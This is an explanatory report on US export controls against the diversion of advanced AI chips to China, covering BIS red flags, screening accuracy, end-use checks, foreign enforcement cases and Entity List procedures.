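A company whose data center is too small for its order may be passing the chips on, but a company with plenty of power can also be a concern, because it could keep the chips and rent out the computing power. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises extra scrutiny of data centers with 10 megawatts or more for AI servers, because they may be able to train models for companies in China and other countries of concern. Ten megawatts would run nearly 1,000 servers like Larkfield's, or about 8,000 chips, before allowing for cooling.

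### Red flags and innocent explanations

The same guidance lists 11 red flags specific to AI chips and data centers. The first row of the table below combines two of them. The explanations and records to check are illustrations and do not come from BIS.

| Official red flag | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought no AI chips before October 2022, or has bought many more since | Demand for AI computing grew rapidly after 2022 | Financing, customer contracts |
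| The address is a home, there is no other site, and the order is too large for personal use | The founder registered the company at home and has not yet supplied the site's address | Lease for the installation site |
| The company has little online presence, or its English and other websites differ in suspicious ways | A known company set it up to finance one project | Confirmation from the parent |
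| The installation address, headquarters or ultimate parent is unknown | The customer is still negotiating for a site or wants confidentiality | Signed site contract, company registers |
| The recipient is a forwarder, bank, mail center or other business with no evident need for AI chips | A forwarder is combining several deliveries | Onward delivery order and receipt |
| The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list | Both rent space in a large building | Unit number, phone number, directors |
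| The end user's location is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | The legal address differs from the data center's | Site visit, utility bill |
| The buyer is in a country for which the chips need a license | The seller has a license | License number and conditions |
| The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | The building is unfinished | Power contract, construction schedule |
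| A cloud provider can't confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | It sells through resellers and doesn't know every user | Customer and ownership records |

The first row shows why a red flag needs further checking. Many honest companies entered the AI business after 2022, and none of them has a purchase history from before October of that year. BIS also suggests checking whether a company was incorporated after that date, which raises the same problem. Morrison Foerster noted that ALX Solutions was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in its case. But an honest startup could have opened the same week.

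A good test of an innocent explanation is hard for a shell company to pass. Larkfield might say that the Hong Kong company is lending it the money. A loan agreement would be some support, but Larkfield could quickly write one. A power contract that the local utility confirms would be harder to fake. BIS recommends that the data center state in writing that it has the right infrastructure and that the end user may operate there. BIS also calls visits by the supplier or an independent auditor a best practice.

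Exporters have to do some of this work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary of the November 2026 rule, chip exporters and data centers must investigate whether parties in Macau or embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. BIS's 2025 guidance says that exporters may not "self-blind", or avoid learning facts that would show they need a license. A customer's refusal to answer questions may be a red flag.

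After these checks, the unexplained Hong Kong payment would justify asking the seller for more documents. This takes little effort and may clear an honest buyer quickly, but if the seller passes the questions on, a dishonest buyer may realize that officials are interested. If the shipment is at a US port and Larkfield can't show that its parent or its site exists, customs officers can detain the servers while BIS investigates. For a shipment leaving Taiwan, BIS would need the seller to hold the goods or the local authorities to act.

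The shared director and the three-month-old parent company could also justify referring Larkfield to enforcement agents, who can obtain bank records and interview witnesses. An end-use check could establish whether the address has a data center. Agents may sometimes prefer to let a shipment leave and follow it, at the risk of losing the chips, because stopping it might not reveal who ordered them.

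### How often a flag is right

Computers can compare far more records than people can, but people still have to investigate the results, which can take a lot of work. CSIS notes that technology suppliers generally leave it to the government to judge whether a company is evading the controls.

Suppose a year's trade includes 20,000 shipments of AI servers and smugglers divert 200 of them, or 1%. A screening program flags 80% of the diverted shipments and 5% of the 19,800 legitimate ones. It therefore catches 160 diverted shipments, misses 40, and wrongly flags 990 legitimate ones. Only 14% of the 1,150 flags are correct, because legitimate shipments far outnumber diverted ones.

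If each flag takes two analyst-days to investigate, the year's flags take 2,300 days, or about ten analyst-years. That would occupy a quarter of the 40 analysts BIS had in December 2024. The program in this example flags about one shipment in 17. This happens to match the share of license applications that the Commerce Screening System flagged in its first two months, but it doesn't show how often that system was right.

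Suppose a second program, as accurate as the first, checks the 1,150 flagged shipments using different information, such as payments instead of company records. If the two programs' errors are independent, the second flags 80% of the 160 diverted shipments, which is 128, and 5% of the 990 legitimate ones, or about 50. About 72% of the remaining flags are then correct, and investigating them takes one analyst about a year and a half instead of ten years.

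The improvement is easier to follow in odds. Before screening, there is one diverted shipment for every 99 honest ones. A program that flags 80% of diverted shipments and 5% of honest ones is 16 times as likely to flag a diverted shipment as an honest one, so a flag raises the odds of diversion from 1:99 to 16:99. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256:99, which is a probability of 72%.

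Analysts who investigate only the shipments that both programs flag have fewer false alarms, but they miss 72 of the 200 diverted shipments, compared with 40 when they use one program. If they investigated every shipment that either program flags, they would catch 192, but they would also have about 1,930 false alarms, and the work would take more than 18 analyst-years.

All of these figures for two programs assume independence, meaning that a flag from the first program doesn't make a flag from the second more likely, either among honest shipments or among diverted ones. Real warning signs often aren't independent. A startup that opened last month has a recent incorporation date, no purchase history and a thin website because it is new, but these can look like three separate signs of diversion.

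Suppose the second program wrongly flags half of the honest shipments that the first one flagged, instead of 5%, and still flags 80% of the diverted ones.

| | Diverted shipments flagged | Honest shipments flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 160 | 990 | 14% |
| Both programs, independent | 128 | about 50 | 72% |
| Both programs, overlapping errors | 128 | 495 | 21% |

In the last case, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 1.6. An analyst who assumed the flags were independent would think a company flagged twice was probably diverting chips, when about four out of five such companies were honest. If the two programs flagged exactly the same shipments, the second flag would add no information.

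Human sources can overlap too. A newspaper article, a tip to BIS and an intelligence report may appear to confirm one another when all three came from the same broker in Shenzhen. An analyst needs to know the original source of each before counting them separately, but that can be difficult to find out when an agency is protecting its source's identity.

The programs can also miss the same shipments if they look at the same features. A careful smuggler can avoid several of the published red flags by buying a company that is several years old, giving it a convincing website and renting a real office. Payments, customs entries from another country and power use are better checks, because a buyer has to do more to make them match its story.

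A good tip helps in a different way, by directing the search to shipments where diversion is more common. If a tip points analysts to 1,000 shipments of which 100 are diverted, the first program alone would flag 80 diverted shipments and 45 legitimate ones. About 64% of its flags would then be correct, even though the program is no more accurate than before.

Faster screening also creates work for the staff who visit and investigate buyers. CSIS found that BIS's analysts, even with poor tools, were already identifying more companies for inspection than the agency's staff could handle.

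## Inspections abroad and help from other governments

Trade and bank records can suggest that a buyer has no use for the servers it ordered, but only a visit can confirm whether the servers are there. An end-use check is called a pre-license check if it takes place before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on a license application, and a post-shipment verification if it takes place after the goods ship. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 were pre-license checks, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress*. A pre-license check can stop AI chips from being shipped, but by the time of a post-shipment verification they may already be gone. The November 2026 rule should allow BIS to make more pre-license checks, because sellers now have to apply for licenses for buyers in five more countries.

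### From the choice of target to the rating

Specialists in the Office of Enforcement Analysis choose which buyers to visit, and a supervisor approves the choice. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how they did this in fiscal 2022 and 2023 for goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus. The specialists searched shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. Other offices in Enforcement Analysis also suggested companies to visit based on intelligence, although BIS had no written procedure for this.

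If a foreign source reports that a reseller in Penang has emptied its server room, an officer can visit and record that the room is empty. BIS can use that observation much more freely than the secret report that prompted the visit.

Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the invoice, transport documents and photographs of the goods from the exporter, along with any license and its conditions. BIS also notifies the company, the host government or both. The company needs notice to have the right person on site, although a dishonest buyer can use that time to prepare.

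At the site, the officer checks that the goods are present and that the buyer is using them as intended. The officer needs serial numbers from the seller to match the servers to a particular shipment. After the visit, the officer writes a report and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying fully, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or wasn't at its address.

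The supervisor decides the final rating. If it is unfavorable, the specialist is supposed to open a lead for BIS agents and put the company on an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of its later license applications. A company with an unverified rating also goes on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate it for the public Unverified List.

The auditors found that staff often missed steps. One specialist searched for shipments from the past year and another went back five years, and most did not know or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. In 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence, so supervisors had to rely mostly on the officer's summary. For seven checks, the specialists couldn't find even the summary. Specialists never put 15 of the 94 unverified companies on the watch list, and they took 706 days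 to add one of the others. Until it was on the list, a company that had turned an officer away could apply for licenses without the extra scrutiny.

### What a favorable result proves

A favorable rating means the officer saw goods that matched the paperwork and found nothing wrong that day. The buyer can still ship the servers to China the following week. The officer may also be unable to tell who is using the machines over the internet. Buyers can also mislead inspectors. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived people who came to inspect servers.

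Suppose 10 of 100 buyers plan to divert their servers, and half of those still have them when the officer arrives. The visits expose five diverters, but the other five receive a favorable rating along with the 90 honest buyers, so one in 19 buyers with that rating still plans to divert. Second visits several months later would catch some of them, but each would take the place of a visit to another buyer.

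In the Russia and Belarus group, 544 of 676 checks ended with a favorable rating. BIS told the auditors that the other 132, nearly 20%, showed that the checks worked. Those results show that officers found many doubtful buyers among those they visited, but not how many dishonest buyers passed or how many were never visited. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS had no real ability to measure how much the checks improved compliance.

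### How many buyers officers can reach

Export Control Officers carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. If there were 11 of them, as the House bill stated, they averaged about 147 checks each, or roughly three a week. BIS's annual report gives no separate figure for AI chips.

An earlier count by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put the 11 officers in nine locations: Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, and new posts in Taiwan and Finland. It also included an enforcement analyst in Canada. As recently as 2024, one officer in Singapore reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Two special agents based in the United States also travel to countries outside the officers' regions. BIS has asked for money to send 40 more officers abroad.

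The auditors criticized BIS for checking less than 1% of exported items. BIS objected that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk. That is fair, and it would be more useful to know what share of the AI servers sent to risky destinations is inspected by an officer. But BIS also refused the auditors' request to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push staff to rush their visits. Without that estimate, it is hard to judge whether 25 or 65 officers would be enough.

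### Why China's consent matters

US officers can enter a building in another country only if the company lets them in and the host government tolerates the visit. In most countries, officers can check goods with few restrictions for up to five years after shipment, according to a December 2023 report by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. China's terms are much stricter.

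US inspections in mainland China take place under an agreement of April 2004, whose text is classified. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reported that China had frustrated US inspection teams for years before that. According to the committee, the agreement allows one full-time US officer to carry out checks in mainland China. The officer must request a visit within 180 days of shipment, and China can refuse. If it agrees, the inspection may happen more than 100 days after the request. China's commerce ministry approves the inspections, according to Reuters' *US adds three Chinese companies to 'Unverified List' requiring additional export checks*.

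These limits affect the H200s that BIS may now license for China. If a seller ships some in March and US officials learn in November that a military laboratory has them, the deadline for requesting a visit has passed. Even if officials learn in time, a three-month wait gives the buyer plenty of time to move the servers. Smuggled chips are even harder to inspect, because the export records don't name the Chinese user, and China would have to agree to a search for chips that its own companies had worked to get.

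A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted the post-shipment checks that BIS approved for mainland China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Checks approved | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

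BIS's own handling of the checks added to the weakness caused by China's terms. Of these 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's system months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million, and its managers learned of this only from the auditors. For 13 checks with bad results, specialists had failed to put the Chinese parties on the watch list. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the finding that it had "not taken adequate action", because the audit covered only one part of its enforcement.

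The sharp rise in 2023 followed a change in US policy in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for putting a company on the Entity List. If a check isn't completed within 60 days, the company goes on the Unverified List. If its government is to blame for the delay and another 60 days pass, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. LexBlog reported that BIS first used this policy against nine Russian entities.

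China seems to have cooperated more after that. In August 2023, BIS took 27 Chinese parties off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, according to the bureau's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). The timing suggests the threat worked, though China also dropped its pandemic restrictions during that fiscal year, which would have made visits easier with or without the threat.

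### The case for a new agreement, and China's position

The House committee wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate the agreement or else restrict exports to China more tightly. It found that the two US officers then in China had made an average of 55 checks a year between 2016 and 2021, when there were about 4,000 active licenses. It thought inspections should ideally take place within 24 hours of a request. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official, called the agreement "an invitation for diversion" because it gave the United States no effective way to confirm who was using the goods.

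The committee's figures end before visits increased in 2023, but its complaint about timing still applies, because more visits on the same terms still leave buyers weeks to prepare. Reopening the agreement could lead China to withdraw from it, and BIS would then lose the visits it has. The committee's answer to that risk was that exports should fall if meaningful checks are impossible.

China's government has publicly linked inspections to trade. In 2006, the US and Chinese commerce departments jointly called full implementation of the 2004 agreement essential to strengthening high-technology trade (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). After the 2023 removals from the Unverified List, China's commerce ministry said they served both countries' interests and credited "frank cooperation and mutual benefit" (Wang, 2023).

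China has been much more hostile to the controls themselves. Its embassy in Washington called the October 2022 measures "technology hegemony", according to a guide by the lawyers Yan and Ma (2022) for companies trying to get off the Unverified List. In 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of turning export controls into a tool (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Revocation of Validated End-User Authorization*).

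China does not object to end-user verification in principle. In measures against Japanese companies, its Ministry of Commerce keeps its own watch list and may remove a company after verifying that it has met its obligations. China would therefore probably want looser US controls in return for faster inspections, but the committee was asking for the opposite.

### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have done

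Police and customs officers in other countries can seize servers and arrest people there, which visiting US officers can't do. These officers act under their own laws, which may not forbid the same things as US law.

In February 2025, Singapore used its fraud law to charge two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with deceiving suppliers about who would end up with their servers. Prosecutors said the case involved transactions worth about $390 million. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, which might contain Nvidia chips, to companies in Singapore that then sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

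Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip had led to the investigation and that Singapore was running it independently. He also said that Singapore had asked US officials whether the servers were subject to US export controls. US information could therefore help the investigation, but there is no public evidence that such information prompted it.

The fraud charges concern what the men allegedly told the sellers, so prosecutors don't need to prove that the servers reached China. Charging fraud suited Singapore, whose government says it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but won't tolerate companies that use deception to evade them. Fraud charges would fail against a buyer whose supplier knew the real destination, because nobody would have deceived the supplier.

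On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of US-origin high-performance AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the country's Strategic Trade Act. It said it was closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

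In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the *Financial Times* that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips. That was pressure to adopt a policy, and Malaysia did not attribute its export permit rule to US intelligence about a particular smuggler. The rule gives Malaysian customs officers a domestic reason to stop a shipment, but they still have to recognize the chips if the exporter has declared something else. Because the rule covers only exports, it doesn't stop Chinese companies from using servers inside Malaysia.

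A case in Taiwan shows how much smuggling a local investigation can stop. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two who had worked for Super Micro, in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The attempt to send the other 56 failed, and they are still in Taiwan.

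According to the indictment, company staff were supposed to visit anyone buying more than eight high-end servers. Prosecutors accuse some defendants of creating fake websites and false information, and describe an Nvidia manager named Chang as the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips. If that is true, an outside inspector would have been a better safeguard than another approval inside the company. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others.

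Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with Taiwan's authorities. This explains how investigators reached those two, but not necessarily what first drew attention to the servers. None of the statements AP reported credited US information.

### How governments share intelligence

US agencies can pass information to a foreign intelligence service through a liaison channel, a standing and usually secret relationship between the two services. The agency that collected the information decides what the partner may see. It normally removes details that could identify the source and forbids the partner to share the rest or use it in court without permission. In a smuggling case, the partner might receive only a company name and a warehouse address. Local customs officers can then inspect the warehouse under their own powers and gather evidence that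 local courts will accept.

Chung argued that some governments are more willing to help secretly than publicly because they fear political or economic backlash. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, trade heavily with both China and the United States. A raid that follows a secret tip looks like ordinary local policing, while a joint announcement with BIS can look like enforcing American policy against a major customer.

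Chung wrote that liaison on AI remained narrow and ad hoc, even though channels already existed, especially within the Five Eyes group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He proposed a standing arrangement that would include the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips or chipmaking equipment. This group would cover Taiwan, where the servers in the Keelung case started out, but not Indonesia, where most of the servers that reached China allegedly stopped on the way. Transit countries such as Indonesia may matter as much as producers for catching smugglers.

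His historical example is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western allies quietly restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee noted that each member could also block another member's exports. An intelligence service that receives a tip has no comparable power or duty.

BIS is also seeking firmer commitments, and says that trade agreements negotiated in fiscal 2025 require several countries to align their export controls with US controls and coordinate on enforcement. A government that signs one is less free to ignore a request, but it has to defend the commitment at home and to China. A government that acts on a secret tip doesn't have to defend its cooperation publicly, but secret tips do less to deter other smugglers, and outsiders can't tell how often they lead to a seizure. If the anonymous tip in Singapore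 had come from a US agency, neither government would have had much reason to say so.

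## How intelligence leads to an Entity List decision

A police raid in Singapore or Taiwan can take servers away from a smuggler, but American companies can still sell to the same buyer the next month. The US government can stop those sales by putting the buyer on the Entity List. The list's license requirement then applies whenever the listed company is the purchaser, a middleman, the recipient or the end user.

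### From nomination to vote

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these departments can nominate a company by sending the chair a proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

If BIS analysts trace a buyer's payments to a hidden owner in China, for example, they can draft a nomination for Commerce to submit. The file might include trade and bank records, a report of a failed end-use check, and classified reports about the owner. The Defense Department could nominate the same buyer based on what it knows about a Chinese weapons laboratory.

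The chair sends the proposal to all members, who have 30 days to vote unless they unanimously agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority, which is three out of four if each department casts one vote, or three out of five when the Treasury takes part. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board above that, and finally to the President. A tied proposal also moves up a level.

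Removing a company or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to take it off.

The 30 days begin when the chair circulates the proposal, but the procedures set no deadline for the chair to circulate it or for BIS to draft and publish the entry after the vote. A nomination can therefore take much longer than a month, and a department that objects to the delay has no vote to appeal until the chair circulates the proposal.

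Intelligence agencies have no seat on the committee, but they supply much of what its members know about hidden owners and military users. Every department on the committee except Commerce has its own intelligence agencies or offices. The National Security Agency, for instance, is part of the Defense Department, and State, Energy and the Treasury each have an intelligence office. A secret report can reach the committee through any of these departments, or BIS can receive it directly and use it in a nomination. The agency that collected the information has a say in what the government may publish.

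### What the evidence has to show

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted, is acting, or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and US courts use similar words for the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone on the street.

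One specific fact about Larkfield Compute, the fictional buyer of 150 servers in Malaysia, is that the money for its order came from a Hong Kong trading company that shares a director with Larkfield's freight forwarder. An official can explain why this suggests diversion. The general observation that many new companies in Malaysia divert chips would not be enough, because it would apply equally to an honest startup.

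The regulation's examples of conduct that can justify a listing include refusing to let inspectors in, giving them false information, and acting in a way that raises the risk of an export violation. The committee doesn't have to find that a violation took place. When BIS listed the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

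Under the October 2022 policy on governments that block end-use checks, a company can qualify for listing through no fault of its own. But the committee can't use this regulation to list any "U.S. person", which includes companies organized under American law. It could list Larkfield and the Hong Kong trading company, but not Larkfield's three-month-old parent in Texas. To act against the parent, the government would have to use other means, such as a civil penalty or a prosecution.

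### Writing a public reason from secret evidence

The committee has to specify which part of the regulations justifies a listing, which goods need a license, and how BIS will treat applications. BIS then publishes the entry in the Federal Register, usually with a short explanation. The procedures don't require it to publish the evidence.

Suppose an intercepted phone call reveals that a trading company bought 40 servers for a military institute on March 3. If the notice repeated the number and the date, the people on the call could work out that someone had been listening. Officials can write that the company acquired US-origin items in support of China's military, which they could have learned from a customs record, a bank or an informant. They can also look for a public record of the same activity, such as a contract on a Chinese procurement website, and base the explanation on that. Listing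 several companies together for one shared reason makes it harder to guess which of them the source knew about.

The amount of detail BIS gives varies. When it added 80 parties to the list on March 25, 2025, it said in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) that two Chinese companies had sold products to listed parties, including Huawei and its chip design affiliate HiSilicon. That at least told the two companies which customers had caused the problem. For 27 others, BIS referred more broadly to acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for China's military modernization.

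A vague reason protects the source but gives the company little to answer. The regulations have explicitly allowed listed companies to request removal since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) issued a rule to that effect. The company writes to the committee's chair, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours. It can argue that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume, or that the committee was wrong to list it. The departments that voted on the listing also vote on the request, and they must all agree to grant it. The company cannot appeal their decision within the Commerce Department.

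The committee also reviews the whole list once a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It checks whether the reasons for each listing still apply and whether the names and addresses are correct, so new intelligence can change an old entry even if no one requests a change.

### The Inspur subsidiaries

BIS put Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, on the Entity List on March 2, 2023, but didn't name its dozens of affiliates. American suppliers such as Intel could keep selling to those affiliates, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported that month, and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department already knew about the gap.

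The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took two years to list six of the subsidiaries, five of them in China and one in Taiwan. They were part of the March 2025 batch, the first additions of President Trump's second term, according to Caixin Global (2025). BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says they were listed for contributing to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, "particularly by acquiring or attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" for Chinese government or military projects. The notice doesn't identify a purchase, a supplier or a particular supercomputer, so readers can't tell whether the evidence came from secret intelligence, public sources or both.

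The entries are more detailed. The one for Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the subsidiary also known as IEIT Systems, includes eight other names and 19 addresses, one of them a mirror factory in Hong Kong. It gives the same street number in Jinan on "Inspur Road", "Wave Road" and "Langchao Road", which are probably one street, since Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave". Someone had to collect these versions so that an exporter checking an order against the list would find a match.

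BIS required a license for every item under its jurisdiction and set a policy of denying applications. The requirement also covers certain foreign-made products that depend on US technology. Goods already on their way on March 25 could still be delivered until April 24.

The listing changed less for AI chips than for the ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and software that a server maker also needs. Sellers had needed a license since November 2023 to send AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, but the subsidiaries had been able to buy much of the rest without one.

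But trade through another company connected to Inspur continued after the March 2025 listings. Aivres, a server maker in California, shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, according to Asia Times' summary of a New York Times investigation. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The New York Times found that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

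Aivres is a California company, so it is presumably a US person, and the committee can't list US persons under the usual regulation. Asia Times calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur that Washington has failed to list, but it is unclear whether Inspur controls it. PC Gamer, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent.

The Journal traced one sale of 32 server racks, worth about $100 million, from Aivres to an Indonesian telecommunications company. A Shanghai startup, INF Tech, then used the 2,300 chips inside them remotely. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for such a sale to an Indonesian company, and 2,300 Blackwell chips far exceed the rule's threshold for controlling remote access. Because these controls depend on the buyer's country and the users'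 nationality, they apply without BIS having to add anyone to the Entity List.

A listing can also fail to stop the organization it names from getting restricted products. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that a Chinese supercomputing center on the Entity List was still getting Nvidia's AI products. The list identifies the buyers that sellers should refuse, but officials still have to find the middlemen who buy for them.

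### Other lists and private letters

The government has several ways to restrict a suspicious buyer, and they need different amounts of evidence.

| | Grounds | Who decides | Effect on sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Specific facts show conduct against US interests, or a significant risk of it | End-User Review Committee | Need a license for the goods in the entry, often everything under BIS's jurisdiction |
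| Military End-User List | The company is a military user in China or another covered country | End-User Review Committee | Need a license for a fixed set of goods |
| Unverified List | BIS couldn't complete an end-use check for reasons outside US control | BIS | Lose license exceptions, and need a signed statement from the buyer for goods that don't require a license |
| Letter to a seller | Unacceptable risk that the buyer is a front for a listed company, or facts that would justify a listing | Senior BIS officials or the committee | The seller that receives the letter needs a license |

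The Unverified List suits cases where an officer finds a locked door and BIS knows little else about the company. It is a public warning to sellers, but the company can still buy goods that need no license if it signs a required statement. The Military End-User List is of limited use against chip smuggling because it applies mostly to less advanced goods, and AI chips already need a license for China. In 2024 BIS proposed changes that might merge it into the Entity List.

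Letters are the fastest of these tools. A senior BIS official can tell a seller, even orally, that it needs a license to supply a particular buyer, as long as a written notice follows within two working days. The regulation specifically covers buyers that may be acting as an "agent, front, or shell company" for a listed party. BIS doesn't have to publish anything, so the buyer may not know why its order has stalled, and the intelligence source is safer than after a public notice.

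But a letter binds only the seller that receives it. Few companies make AI servers, so a handful of letters could stop most direct sales to a suspicious buyer. However, a reseller in Dubai with servers in its warehouse can still ship them to Larkfield without knowing of any concern, even if BIS has written to Nvidia and two server makers. To reach the resellers, BIS would have to write to each one or publish a listing.

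### New companies and the 50% rule

Listing by name works best against an organization that can't easily change its name, such as a chip factory or a university. The owner of a shell company has no factory or reputation to lose and can register another company within days, while the committee may take 30 days just to vote. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019 but didn't list Nettrix and three other companies in the same field until March 2025, although it found that they had given Sugon significant manufacturing capabilities.

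One partial solution is to list an address. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the committee can do this when several listed companies share an address or when BIS doesn't know the name of the company there. The license requirement then applies to everyone who uses the address, including any company that moves in later. This still covers a smuggler who renames the company, unless the smuggler also moves, and it can affect honest tenants.

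In September 2025 BIS tried a broader approach. Until then, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. In the rule that ended this practice, BIS wrote that listed companies could exploit the gap by creating new foreign companies, and that adding these to the list one at a time had taken a great deal of effort (Federal Register, 2025).

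The new rule, usually called the affiliates rule, automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties owned at least 50%. The rule combined listed parties' stakes, so it covered a buyer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. Restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule covered the third company too, even though the listed company indirectly owned only a quarter of it.

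The rule didn't cover a company just below the threshold, but BIS said that significant minority ownership or overlapping boards were red flags. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of its customer but couldn't find out how much, it had to resolve the question, find an applicable license exception or apply for a license before shipping. A seller could also be liable for breaking the rule even if it didn't know who owned its customer.

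The rule changed what officials could do with information about ownership. Without it, an analyst who discovers that a listed company owns 60% of a buyer in Malaysia has to nominate the buyer and wait for the committee to decide. With the rule in force, the buyer would already be restricted, and BIS could tell sellers who owns it.

The rule would have done less against a well-hidden shell company. If the person who really controls Larkfield registers it in a cousin's name, no listed company owns any of it on paper. Someone would still need to discover the real owner, perhaps from a bank record or an intercepted message. The rule also would not have covered Aivres, because it dealt with foreign affiliates. Aivres's parent was below the threshold too, if Inspur held only a third of it.

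BIS admitted that the rule would make more work for exporters. The government's public list of restricted parties would no longer be complete, so sellers would have to research their customers' owners, including some in countries with poor company records. BIS argued that many sellers were already doing this research because the Treasury has long used a similar 50% test for financial sanctions.

The rule was in force for six weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not BIS, announced its suspension in a television interview on October 30, 2025, as ArentFox Schiff pointed out. A White House statement followed on November 1, after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the suspension as part of an exchange between the two governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the rule for one year from November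 10.

BIS has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry extended its suspension for two months from November 10, 2026, and tied the decision to the latest round of trade talks. The affiliates rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again or replaces the rule. For now, a separate company that a listed party owns outright is outside the Entity List unless the committee names it or its address.

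### Why information may not lead to a listing

A strong file doesn't always lead to a nomination. Investigators may ask for a delay because a listing warns the whole network, whose members may then destroy records or move servers before agents can get a warrant. The agency that provided the key report may also refuse to allow even a general public explanation for the listing if only two people could have known the fact it relies on.

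Commerce also has reason to hesitate because its job includes helping American companies sell abroad. When it announced the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while preventing its misuse. These aims conflict when the buyer is a fast-growing cloud company that has bought $1 billion worth of servers and may be renting some to the wrong customers, rather than a clear smuggler. The government also collects a quarter of the revenue from approved H200 sales to China, so listing one of those buyers would cost it money.

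Other departments can outvote Commerce, which limits this problem. But Commerce chairs the committee, circulates the proposals and publishes the results, so it can slow a listing at several points without voting against it.

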